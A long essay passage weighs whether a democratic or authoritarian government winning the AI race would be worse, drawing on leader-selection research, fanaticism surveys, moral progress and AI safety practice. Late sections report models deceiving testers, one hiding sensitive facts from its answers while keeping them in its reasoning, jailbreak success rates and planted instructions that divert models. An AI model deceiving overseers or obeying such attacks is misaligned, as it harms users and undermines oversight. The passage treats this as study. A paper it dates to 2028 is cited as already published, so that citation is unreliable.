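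Voters may like some of these traits because they are useful. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) used personality ratings from historical experts to estimate the psychopathic traits of the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. According to Nai and Toros's summary, bolder presidents tended to perform better in crises and in dealing with Congress, but narcissism and other psychopathic traits were associated with tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates. More reassuringly, Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility in a questionnaire, though politicians have a motive to give flattering answers.

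Only one of these studies, *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025), compares leaders from different political systems on the same scale. In it, 149 experts rated 13 leaders who were central to the Suez crisis of 1956, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 or the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The high scorers came from different political systems. Thirteen leaders, all involved in crises, are far too few to show that democracies and autocracies choose equally bad people, but the results do suggest that neither system reliably keeps such people out.

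### Four ways to power

Autocrats reach power in several ways, which probably favour different kinds of people. Each has produced both terrible rulers and fairly good ones.

| Way to power | Who decides | What it may reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters, after scrutiny by rivals and the press | Charm, confidence and skill at attacking opponents | Nelson Mandela; Rodrigo Duterte |
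| Party promotion | Senior colleagues | Patience, loyalty and skill at intrigue | Mikhail Gorbachev; Joseph Stalin |
| Inheritance | Custom, or the previous ruler | Little except birth | Juan Carlos I of Spain; Bashar al-Assad |
| Coup | Armed supporters | Ruthlessness and an appetite for risk | The officers who freed Portugal in 1974; Idi Amin |

One advantage of party promotion over elections is that party colleagues have often worked with a candidate for decades, while voters mostly see a performance. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former associates about a person, because deceiving them is harder than faking answers on a questionnaire. But colleagues may be afraid of the candidate or hope to get a job from them. Lenin wrote that Stalin was too rude and that the party should find a way to remove him as general secretary. Stalin kept the post, which gave him control over appointments,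 and used it to defeat his rivals.

Inheritance comes closest to choosing a ruler at random, although a cruel founder may pass on his genes and his methods. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor when his elder brother's death in a car crash made him the heir. He later fought a civil war in which hundreds of thousands of people died.

Coups probably select the worst people on average, since plotters must usually be willing to kill and to risk being killed. But the Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship and allowed free elections the following year. Elections differ from the other three mainly because they also give people a regular chance to remove whoever they chose.

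### One ruler or a party?

Some autocracies can also get rid of a bad leader. In a party-led regime, senior colleagues share power and may be able to overrule or replace the leader. Soviet leaders dismissed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly because they were tired of his erratic decisions. Nobody removed Stalin, who had turned a party-led regime into a personalist one by killing anyone who might have tried.

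The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictators start more military conflicts with other countries, while civilian leaders who answer to a party elite are about as cautious as democratic leaders.

China is probably best described as a party-led regime that has become much more personalist. After Mao, the party developed rules and customs about retirement, and power passed fairly smoothly from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao and then, in 2012, to Xi Jinping. Xi had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022, with no obvious successor. In October 2025 the party expelled one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the army, and in January 2026 the authorities announced an investigation into the other. But the party still has more than 100 million members and an organisation that could outlive Xi.

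This makes Xi's character more important than Hu's was. But Xi is 73, so if advanced AI takes another 10 or 15 years to arrive, someone else may rule China by then. Advanced AI could also make any Chinese leader less dependent on the colleagues who might otherwise remove him.

### Who would use AI to seize power?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that a person who used AI to take over the world would probably be worse than average. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and those willing to seize power for themselves or a small group are more likely to have malevolent traits.

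The share of attempts to seize power that come from strongly malevolent people depends on how much more willing they are than others to try. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of the people who have a chance to seize power. If each were ten times as likely as the others to try, they would account for about 17 per cent of attempts. If each were three times as likely, they would account for about 6 per cent.

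AI might weaken the selection by making it easier to seize power. Past plotters had to persuade armed men to join them and risk execution if they failed, which put most people off. Someone who already controlled the most powerful model might need much less courage or cruelty. Having the right job at the right time might matter most, so the person who seized power could be a fairly ordinary engineer or manager. Some might act because they sincerely feared what a rival would do with the same opportunity.

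Althaus, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, accept that AI could widen the pool of plotters in this way, and that malevolent people and fanatics might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They still worry more about these people because of what would happen if they succeeded. Ruthless people could also gain an advantage earlier, if they are better at getting the jobs that give control over the AI.

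Davidson also mentions a more hopeful possibility. Selfish people often mistreat others for gain, and a ruler with complete security and enormous wealth would have much less to gain. This is some comfort about narcissists and Machiavellians, but not about sadists or people who want revenge, because they want the suffering itself.

This argument applies to a coup in any country, so it doesn't straightforwardly favour democracies. An American who used AI to destroy American democracy would have passed through the selection Davidson describes, but a Chinese leader who rose through the party might not have, since he would already be in power when the AI arrived. If a democracy wins the race and then falls to a coup, its new ruler could be a worse person than the autocrat it was racing against.

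### Fanatics

A ruler without any malevolent traits can also do terrible harm. Althaus, Harris and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a belief that humanity is divided into good people and evil enemies, and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Many fanatics are sincere, and some will die for their cause, which a selfish psychopath would be unlikely to do. The leaders of fanatical movements often have malevolent traits as well, which their followers are too devoted to notice.

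By the researchers' count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical groups and governments caused 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence in that period. When the deaths are sorted by type of government instead, totalitarian regimes caused 60 per cent, other authoritarian regimes 30 per cent and democracies less than 3 per cent. The researchers say they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. They left out accidental famines. They also left out the transatlantic slave trade, because most of its victims died before 1800.

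Counting deaths by who did the killing can also make democracies look less responsible than they were. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them accused of being communists. The American and British governments encouraged the campaign because of their anti-communism, which they regarded as entirely reasonable.

Fanaticism seems a smaller reason to fear China today than it was under Mao. Althaus, Harris and colleagues name only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly run by fanatics. Together these have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. They describe the Chinese Communist Party as pragmatic by comparison, and guess that between 5 and 25 per cent of its members truly believe in its ideology and that most of the rest are careerists.

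A fanatic who took over an autocracy would inherit censors, secret police and a single party, whereas one who won an election would first have to dismantle the courts and the opposition. Hitler did this within months, but many others have failed. An AI that faithfully obeyed its owner would make either fanatic more dangerous, and fanatics are especially unlikely to ask it whether they are wrong.

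### Would people create hell?

Fanatics might use advanced AI to punish their enemies, possibly forever. To find out how many people would approve, Althaus, Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept only the answers of the 1,084 who passed attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met some other conditions.

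The survey asked whether people agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever. Two similar statements proposed, without mentioning hell, a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The strict measure counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. Depending on the statement, about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans met this measure. One of the researchers suggested that if the results hold up, they count against a future dominated by China.

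A reader then found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. The researchers explained that the table covered 2,980 people, including many who had not been paying attention. Among those who passed the attention checks, a quarter of Chinese respondents said 10 per cent or more. The reader replied that such a big change suggested more people in China had answered carelessly, and that some careless answers had probably passed the checks.

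Clare Harris, who analysed the data, answered that people who clicked at random would rarely meet the strict measure, and that the results were similar without any attention checks. This is a good answer about random clicking. "Forever" was the last of 11 options, so someone who chose every answer at random would qualify only about 4 per cent of the time, and such people would lower the figures for China. The answer is weaker for people who agreed with everything and always picked the last option. They could qualify easily, although one of the other checks would have caught some of them.

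The samples are a bigger problem. The researchers recruited the Americans and the Chinese through different websites, and 39 per cent of the Americans were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent in an American sample from the website used in China. The 1,084 respondents also averaged only about 180 per country, so a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The survey is decent evidence that a disturbing minority in several countries will endorse eternal torture on a questionnaire, but poor evidence that the Chinese are more vindictive than Americans.

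Even a real difference between the two publics might not matter much. Chinese citizens do not choose their leaders, and the party promotes people for reasons that have little to do with their views on hell. A public's wish for revenge would probably influence policy more in a democracy, where politicians can win votes by promising harsher punishment. An answer to a strange hypothetical question is also a poor guide to what someone would do with real power, although Althaus, Harris and colleagues point out that giving an order to a superintelligence might be as easy as answering a survey.

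### Choosing a ruler and removing one

Neither democracy nor autocracy reliably keeps malevolent people out of power, so the difference in risk between them probably depends mostly on how well each restrains such people once they take office. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that any ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being strongly malevolent, and that institutions fail to restrain such a ruler 20 per cent of the time in a democracy and 80 per cent of the time in an autocracy. The chance of an unrestrained malevolent ruler is then 2 per cent in the democracy and 8 per cent in the autocracy. If both restrained rulers equally well, autocracies would have to choose malevolent rulers four times as often to produce the same fourfold difference. Research on personality doesn't show a difference that large, though coups and personalist regimes may well select worse people than elections do.

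The gap therefore depends on democratic restraints surviving the arrival of advanced AI. If restraints failed 80 per cent of the time in the democracy too, the two chances would be equal.

Being able to remove leaders matters for a similar reason. If each new leader has a 10 per cent chance of being malevolent, a democracy that changes its leader every five years will have eight leaders in 40 years, and a 57 per cent chance that at least one is malevolent. An autocracy whose leaders last 20 years each will have two, and a 19 per cent chance. On average, both spend a tenth of the time under a malevolent leader. But the democracy's bad leaders have to leave after five years, while the autocracy's may have decades to kill their rivals, start wars and choose successors like themselves.

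Advanced AI could turn a democracy's regular changes of leader from an advantage into a risk. If any leader could use AI to stay in power permanently, a single malevolent one would be enough to end the democracy, and each new leader it elected would bring that risk. Regular elections would then protect people only if the limits on each leader held throughout their term.

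## Would a democratic winner leave more room for moral progress?

A well-meaning ruler can still be badly wrong. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, yet he owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. If his generation had been able to make its values permanent, slavery might never have ended. People today probably make moral mistakes that their descendants would find just as shocking. The greatest loss under an authoritarian winner might be that people stopped discovering such mistakes, even if they lived comfortably and nobody persecuted them.

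### Comfortable, but far from the best

OscarD (2025) defends a version of this argument in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* OscarD, who works on AI governance, judges a future mostly by how well lives go in it and doesn't treat democracy or human rights as valuable in themselves. OscarD tentatively expects the average person to live fairly well in a future run by the CCP.

One reason is that secure rulers have less need to repress people. A government that nobody could overthrow might tolerate protests and criticism, and small drones could stop anyone who turned violent. Superintelligence might also let central planners compete with markets, or at least avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, which led to China's 1959–1961 famine. OscarD also expects the persecution of minorities to affect only a tiny share of all the people who ever live, because nearly everyone in such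 a future would be culturally Han Chinese.

That last point is less comforting than it sounds. Minorities would be rare because the government had assimilated them by force or left them out when it settled space and created digital minds. An average over the people who exist excludes everyone whose culture disappeared. The point about repression is also uncertain, and OscarD concedes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control. But a regime that designed its citizens to be loyal, as MacAskill imagines in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), might have neither fear nor dissent.

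Chinese people do not seem especially unhappy now. A commenter on OscarD's essay cited World Happiness Report figures for how people rate their own lives, which average 5.9 in China, 6.0 in South Korea and 6.7 in Taiwan.

OscarD still prefers an American lead, because a pleasant future could be far worse than the best possible one. Over recent centuries people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations, and OscarD has the impression that most of these changes began in the West. If the future contains vast numbers of digital minds, a society's willingness to take strange moral ideas seriously could matter more than how it treats anyone alive today.

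The importance of moral progress depends largely on how demanding the best future is. If health, safety and plenty already provide most of what is valuable, a society that stopped learning would lose little. But if the best future requires answers to unsettled questions, such as which digital minds can suffer, that society could lose nearly all the value it might have achieved.

### Why free discussion might improve people's values

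John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* in 1859. An opinion the authorities suppress may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe what they do. Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living so that others could see the results.

Voting by itself does not have the same benefits. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so a vote among people who share a prejudice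 will usually confirm it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), prefers John Dewey's account of democracy as a way of running experiments. People in different situations know different things about a problem, and they pool this knowledge through discussion. The government then tries a policy and learns from protests and elections when it has failed.

Autocracies also experiment, and they can be very good at technology. The political scientist Jennifer Lind, a guest on Hendrix's *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (2026), uses the term "smart authoritarianism" for a strategy that keeps political control while limiting the economic damage from repression. Moral criticism is harder to allow selectively, because the idea that the government is wronging a group of people threatens those in power in a way that a better battery does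 not.

MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents, and that a dictator need never face such opponents. A dictator could instead ask a superintelligent adviser. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may be so alien that a ruler who heard them would not want to act on them. If there are none, different people have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions when they reflect.

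Both problems would also affect voters. But when many people share power, at least a few of them may reach good values and act on them. Suppose each powerful person independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, a figure chosen arbitrarily. The chance that at least one does is then 1 per cent with a dictator, about 7 per cent with a committee of seven and 63 per cent with a hundred people.

These few would still need some influence over the outcome, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think they could gain it by trading. If most people wanted only a pleasant life in the Milky Way, for example, a minority with more ambitious ideals might get the other galaxies in return for very little. The possibility of such trades is a reason to want power spread widely, even if debate changes nobody's mind.

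### Bell's case for choosing rulers on merit

Daniel A. Bell, a political theorist who has taught for many years at Chinese universities, thinks democracies have less to teach China than Westerners suppose. He defends political meritocracy, in which the state uses examinations and decades of work in lower posts to select senior officials for ability and virtue. He would combine this with local democracy.

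One of Bell's main objections to elections in his *Introduction to The China Model* (2018) is that voters almost always put themselves ahead of non-voters, such as foreigners and future generations. This is a serious problem for the hope that democracy will lead to moral progress, because most of the beings affected by advanced AI will be unable to vote when people make the important decisions. A government of carefully chosen officials could in principle represent them better. Bell also points to China's record of lifting 800 million people out of poverty and fighting no wars since 1979.

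The National Interest's *Beijing Bull* replies that unelected leaders have the same irrational biases as voters, without public criticism to correct them. The New Rambler's *Meritocracy with Chinese Characteristics* criticises Bell for using the United States as his model of what is wrong with democracy. The legal scholar Zhang Qianfan, who debates Bell in their *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* (2025), thinks elections are the best way to achieve good government and to prevent abuses of power. They also discuss who should define merit. Officials who choose their successors by today's idea of virtue will tend to pass on its mistakes.

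Bell's own experience supports his critics to some extent. As a dean at Shandong University in early 2022, he had to enforce Covid lockdowns that he says were clearly doomed to fail. In *Author's Response*, Bell (2026) admits he is more pessimistic because China has become more centralised and repressive. He blames American pressure, the enemies the leadership made through its anti-corruption campaign, and the return of Marxist ideology. He still expects a younger generation of leaders to be more open, but he adds that no one could publish his exchange with his critics in mainland China.

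Bell wants more freedom of speech, so the system he recommends might correct its moral mistakes quite well. But if China won a race to advanced AI in the next few years, its current leadership would control the AI.

### Where did earlier reforms come from?

The campaign against the slave trade shows how much free discussion can achieve without full democracy. British campaigners organised from 1787, using petitions, sugar boycotts and the memoirs of formerly enslaved people. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, when most British men and all British women still had no vote. The United States gave the vote to far more of its white men, but ended slavery only in 1865, after a civil war. Russia's tsar had already freed the serfs by decree in 1861.

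An autocrat can also undo a reform by decree. France's revolutionary assembly abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

Communist governments were ahead of many democracies on some women's rights. OscarD mentions the high employment of Soviet women, and the CCP banned arranged marriage and concubinage in 1950. But the CCP regards independent campaigners as a threat. In 2015 Chinese police detained five feminists who had planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment. In 2024 a court sentenced Huang Xueqin, a journalist who had helped women report sexual harassment, to five years in prison. An autocracy can introduce reforms its leaders already believe in, but it often silences the people who would argue for further reforms.

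Britain passed an early national law against cruelty to farm animals in 1822, and campaigns for animals have since been strongest in democracies. But Nazi Germany passed a broad animal protection law in 1933, so concern for animals can coexist with extreme cruelty to people.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against reading too much into this history. People with modern Western values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Liberal values may also have spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Or liberal values may have spread because liberal societies had stronger economies, as Duvenaud argued about democracy, and AI could remove that advantage.

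### Culture or government?

If Chinese and American values differ mainly because of culture, a democratic China might not learn any faster. In the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, Chinese respondents are less religious than Americans and less accepting of homosexuality. They also put less emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance and having a say in public decisions. But about 60 per cent of them say that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of Americans. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that values across the world tend to shift towards self-expression as economies move beyond industry, so part of the difference may be due to China's later development. People in China may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

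Taiwan allows a better comparison because it shares much of its culture with the mainland but has had a different government. It was under martial law until 1987 and first elected its president directly in 1996. In 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Women hold about two-fifths of the seats in its legislature, while no woman has ever sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the CCP. OscarD concludes that the mainland's system of government is a bigger obstacle than Chinese values.

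Taiwan's voters, however, rejected same-sex marriage in a 2018 referendum. The legislature still had to carry out a 2017 constitutional court ruling in favour of same-sex couples. Independent courts and the freedom to campaign seem to have mattered more than majority opinion. Taiwan still has the death penalty, which most of its people support.

Taiwan is also much richer than the mainland, and Japan ruled it for 50 years. Singapore helps to separate the effect of wealth from that of government, because it is even richer than Taiwan, its population is mostly ethnic Chinese, and the same party has ruled it since 1959. It kept a law against sex between men until 2022, and then changed its constitution to protect its definition of marriage from legal challenges. So wealth alone probably does not explain what happened in Taiwan, though a few reforms in three places are weak evidence.

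Bell's *One World, Two Systems* (2016) argues that a small society can tolerate populism and short-sighted voters, while mainland China's decisions affect hundreds of millions of people and the rest of the world. But the more people a government's mistakes affect, the more it needs critics who can point them out.

### Free societies can keep bad values too

Factory farming is the clearest case of a possible moral disaster that democracies have not corrected. It did not exist in 1900, and farmers in democracies did much to develop it. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. They point out that people have often ended discrimination by organising and speaking for themselves, which farmed animals cannot do. Digital minds might not speak for themselves either, since companies could design them never to complain.

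Democratic politics can even obstruct a solution. A commenter asked OscarD whether China's practical attitude to technology might lead it to adopt meat substitutes sooner than the United States, where they are more politically divisive. OscarD found this plausible. Several American states have banned the sale of meat grown from cells.

Free societies also give fanatics room to recruit. Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, observed that belief in eternal divine punishment is much more common in the West than in China. The survey of attitudes to eternal punishment was weak evidence for the opposite. Free societies also let people argue against fanatics, though argument would achieve little against zealots who had altered their own minds to remove all doubt. MacAskill adds that communities might press their members to alter their minds in this way.

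A commenter named titotal objected that OscarD treats the CCP's current outlook as fixed, although it has changed enormously several times in the past century. OscarD replied that superintelligence could let the people in power keep their values from changing. Many of the earlier changes followed a leader's death, so this reply is strong if AI also extends a leader's life or preserves his doctrine after he dies, but much weaker otherwise.

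### Should anyone lock in democracy?

A democratic winner could also end moral progress by making its own system permanent. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race and AI enforces institutions based on its founders' liberal ideas, some of the founders' values could last an extremely long time.

Their constitution shows why this might be a mistake. It prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress was able to ban the trade once that rule expired. The constitution also guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to give it up. This rule has no end date, so Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. If AI had enforced the whole document forever, Americans could never have replaced the parts that most of them came to reject.

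But leaving everything open is dangerous too, because a majority could vote democracy away or a tyrant could abolish it. MacAskill would protect a process instead of a result. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares this to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which in his view fixed a way of deliberating that still allowed experiments. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Jefferson similarly wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. MacAskill would also delay lasting decisions about space and the rights of AI systems, and stop any single country, even a democracy, from dominating the world.

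Expiry dates are risky because they give whoever is in power a chance to rewrite the rules. Someone also has to decide who can vote on renewal, including whether digital minds can. A few permanent rights might therefore be necessary, such as the right to criticise the government, to leave, and to remove its leaders. These rights would still rule out some futures that might turn out to be better, but far fewer than a dictator's doctrine would. They would also protect the people most likely to notice a mistake.

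### Giving a dictator a share of space

A race might also end with a deal instead of a winner. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, presents "Plan A", a verified agreement between the United States and China. It would slow progress so that superintelligence arrived around 2040, make research transparent, spread AI among many companies and countries, and arrange for new computing power to be destroyed if the deal broke down.

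These principles do not divide up space. But if each government could do what it liked with its own AI, China's rulers might end up with a permanent share of space, perhaps in proportion to China's population. One critic feared in 2026 that such a division could give a dictator arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people. The division could last if distant star systems are easy to defend.

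Divided control would still be better for moral learning than a single dictatorship. People in the free part could keep learning, and might trade with the dictator for better treatment of his subjects. For instance, a ruler who mainly wanted monuments to himself might agree to ban cruelty in return for more building material. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that bargaining also makes threats possible. A ruler who did not care about suffering could threaten to create it to extort resources from people who did, so even a small dictatorship could do great damage.

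An agreement could try to prevent this by banning the creation of beings that suffer terribly, guaranteeing people the right to leave, and postponing all claims beyond the solar system. The best time to negotiate such terms would be before either side had begun settling space. A dictator might accept limits on distant galaxies more readily than limits at home, because his present power doesn't depend on those galaxies.

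## Which kind of government would handle dangerous AI more safely?

Differences in values between governments would hardly matter if a superintelligence escaped human control. If authoritarian governments were much better at preventing that, someone could dislike everything else about them and still want them to lead in AI.

### A party that tolerates no rivals

The June 2026 LessWrong essay that questioned the accepted wisdom about an American victory makes this case for China. Its author calls the CCP's motives deplorable but thinks they may be useful here, because a party that allows no rival would see a datacentre full of geniuses as something like an invading army and would want a way to stop it.

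The essay draws on Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders. In May 2025 Shih told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the party was very afraid that someone, even one of its own members, would use AI to usurp its power. He cited a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of cybersecurity, said China should not go all out on AI without also developing the brakes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, also reports that one of China's top seven officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. Shih expects the party to put people with the authority to stop AI in every agency and company that uses it. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, already has such a person, because every major Chinese internet company does.

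The Chinese government can act quickly against companies. In November 2020 it halted the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. The following year it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a huge industry.

The essay also argues that China is more willing than the United States to slow AI down. Beijing has been refusing Nvidia's H200 chips, although Washington now allows their sale, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI. Both policies probably slow Chinese companies a little, but neither is evidence of concern about losing control of AI. As the essay acknowledges, refusing the chips helps China's own chipmakers, which the country may need to win a longer race. The rulings make it more expensive to replace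 workers, but they don't stop anyone from training a more dangerous model.

Shih's example of what would make officials restrain AI is also less reassuring than the essay suggests. He imagined AI spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. An AI secretly planning to escape would have no reason to cause such alarm. Shih also expected the government to invest heavily in AI and help DeepSeek get chips.

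China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and for officials it includes the party's security. A model that never criticises Xi Jinping could count as very safe in this sense and still deceive its developers.

The party's fear of rivals also conflicts with its desire for control. A ruler who replaced soldiers and police with AI would be arming the rival he was supposed to fear and dismissing the people who might have switched it off.

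Political control might even make AI harder to align, because training a model to conceal facts about Chinese politics could teach it to deceive. The June 2026 essay looked for evidence of this and found none. In one recent comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived least often, about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 47 and 59 per cent for two OpenAI models. But those two were the only American models in the test, and they were far from the country's best. The essay also mentions an audit in which DeepSeek's model often included politically sensitive facts in its private reasoning but left them out of its answer. If this behaviour spread to other subjects, it would be harder to tell from a model's answers what it was planning.

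### Accidents and bad news

The power to stop a dangerous project is useful only if the people who hold it learn of the danger. The Soviet Union's handling of Chernobyl shows how warnings can fail to reach the people who need them. In 1983, tests on a reactor of the same type at another power station showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers neither fixed the fault in time nor made sure operators understood it. On 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded. Moscow admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

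Democracies can also fail to pass on a warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a nuclear power station in Ohio and misled the operators. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that this could lead to a serious accident, but the company did not alert other power stations before the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The main differences from Chernobyl were a strong containment building, which kept in most of the radiation, and the investigation afterwards. A presidential commission published a critical report within seven months. Soviet officials mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators, and international nuclear experts did not give the design its full share of the blame until 1992.

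Early signs of dangerous AI may also appear in one company before the others. China suppressed this kind of early warning in the first weeks of Covid-19. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues about the new disease on 30 December 2019, and the police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours. On 14 January national health officials privately warned their provincial colleagues to prepare for a major outbreak, but the public did not learn that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Researchers at the University of Southampton estimated that if China had acted three weeks earlier, it would have had 95 per cent fewer cases by the end of February.

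Once China's leaders decided to act, however, they locked down Wuhan within three days and soon brought the outbreak under control. The United States had weeks of public warning, responded slowly, and lost more than a million people. Taiwan and South Korea, also democracies, did much better. Covid is therefore good evidence that autocracies hide bad news, but weak evidence about which kind of government responds better to it.

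A Chinese engineer who discovered that a model was deceiving its testers would probably have to report it privately to superiors or the party, who might not want to know. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* says an expert draft of a Chinese AI law would protect whistleblowers, but it is only a draft. Official test results are also hard to use. CAICT, a state research institute, found high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so the public can't tell which companies to worry about.

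### Do democracies act on warnings?

Americans have heard many warnings about AI, often from the people building it. In 2023 prominent researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the companies ignored them. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking democracies, warned that AI was months away from dramatically increasing cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

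The American government has also kept safety information to itself. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that government scientists tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do.

One reason for inaction is that AI companies have money and a persuasive argument about the race with China. Transformer describes how they promote the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, often to oppose regulation. Polls show that Americans are sceptical of AI, but Congress has not passed a major law to make advanced AI safer. California and the European Union have done more, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that companies do not yet meet the standards in the EU's code of practice.

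Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems eager to slow down AI development. When Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. When Trump and Xi met later that month, they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to slow down.

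An autocracy may therefore be less likely to hear a warning and more likely to act on it. For illustration, if a warning had a 40 per cent chance of reaching China's leaders, and they then stopped the project 75 per cent of the time, they would stop 30 per cent of dangerous projects. American leaders would stop the same share if they had a 90 per cent chance of hearing the warning but acted on it only a third of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, but a government's power to act is no reason to trust it with dangerous AI if its officials are afraid to report problems.

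### What the companies do now

Anthropic's 2028 paper claims that Chinese companies' safety practices are well behind those of American ones. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A larger and more recent count also showed little disclosure. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). However, few companies anywhere published such tests in 2021, and the Chinese companies may have done other tests privately.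 The count also includes no comparable figure for American companies.

Anthropic also cites a test of how easily people could get models to help with harmful requests. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports the results. Under a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's model was also 12 times as likely, on average, to obey malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task. The US commerce secretary used the report to declare that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was not a disinterested judge, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, the evaluation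 covers only one Chinese company.

Later Chinese models vary more. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of the public attacks hijacked it. But it never refused when given ten practical tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

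Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also did nothing to stop testers from using it for cyberattacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it was less capable than the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the American models, with some of their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5.

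Both Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. A high refusal rate therefore offers little protection against a determined criminal, wherever the developer is based.

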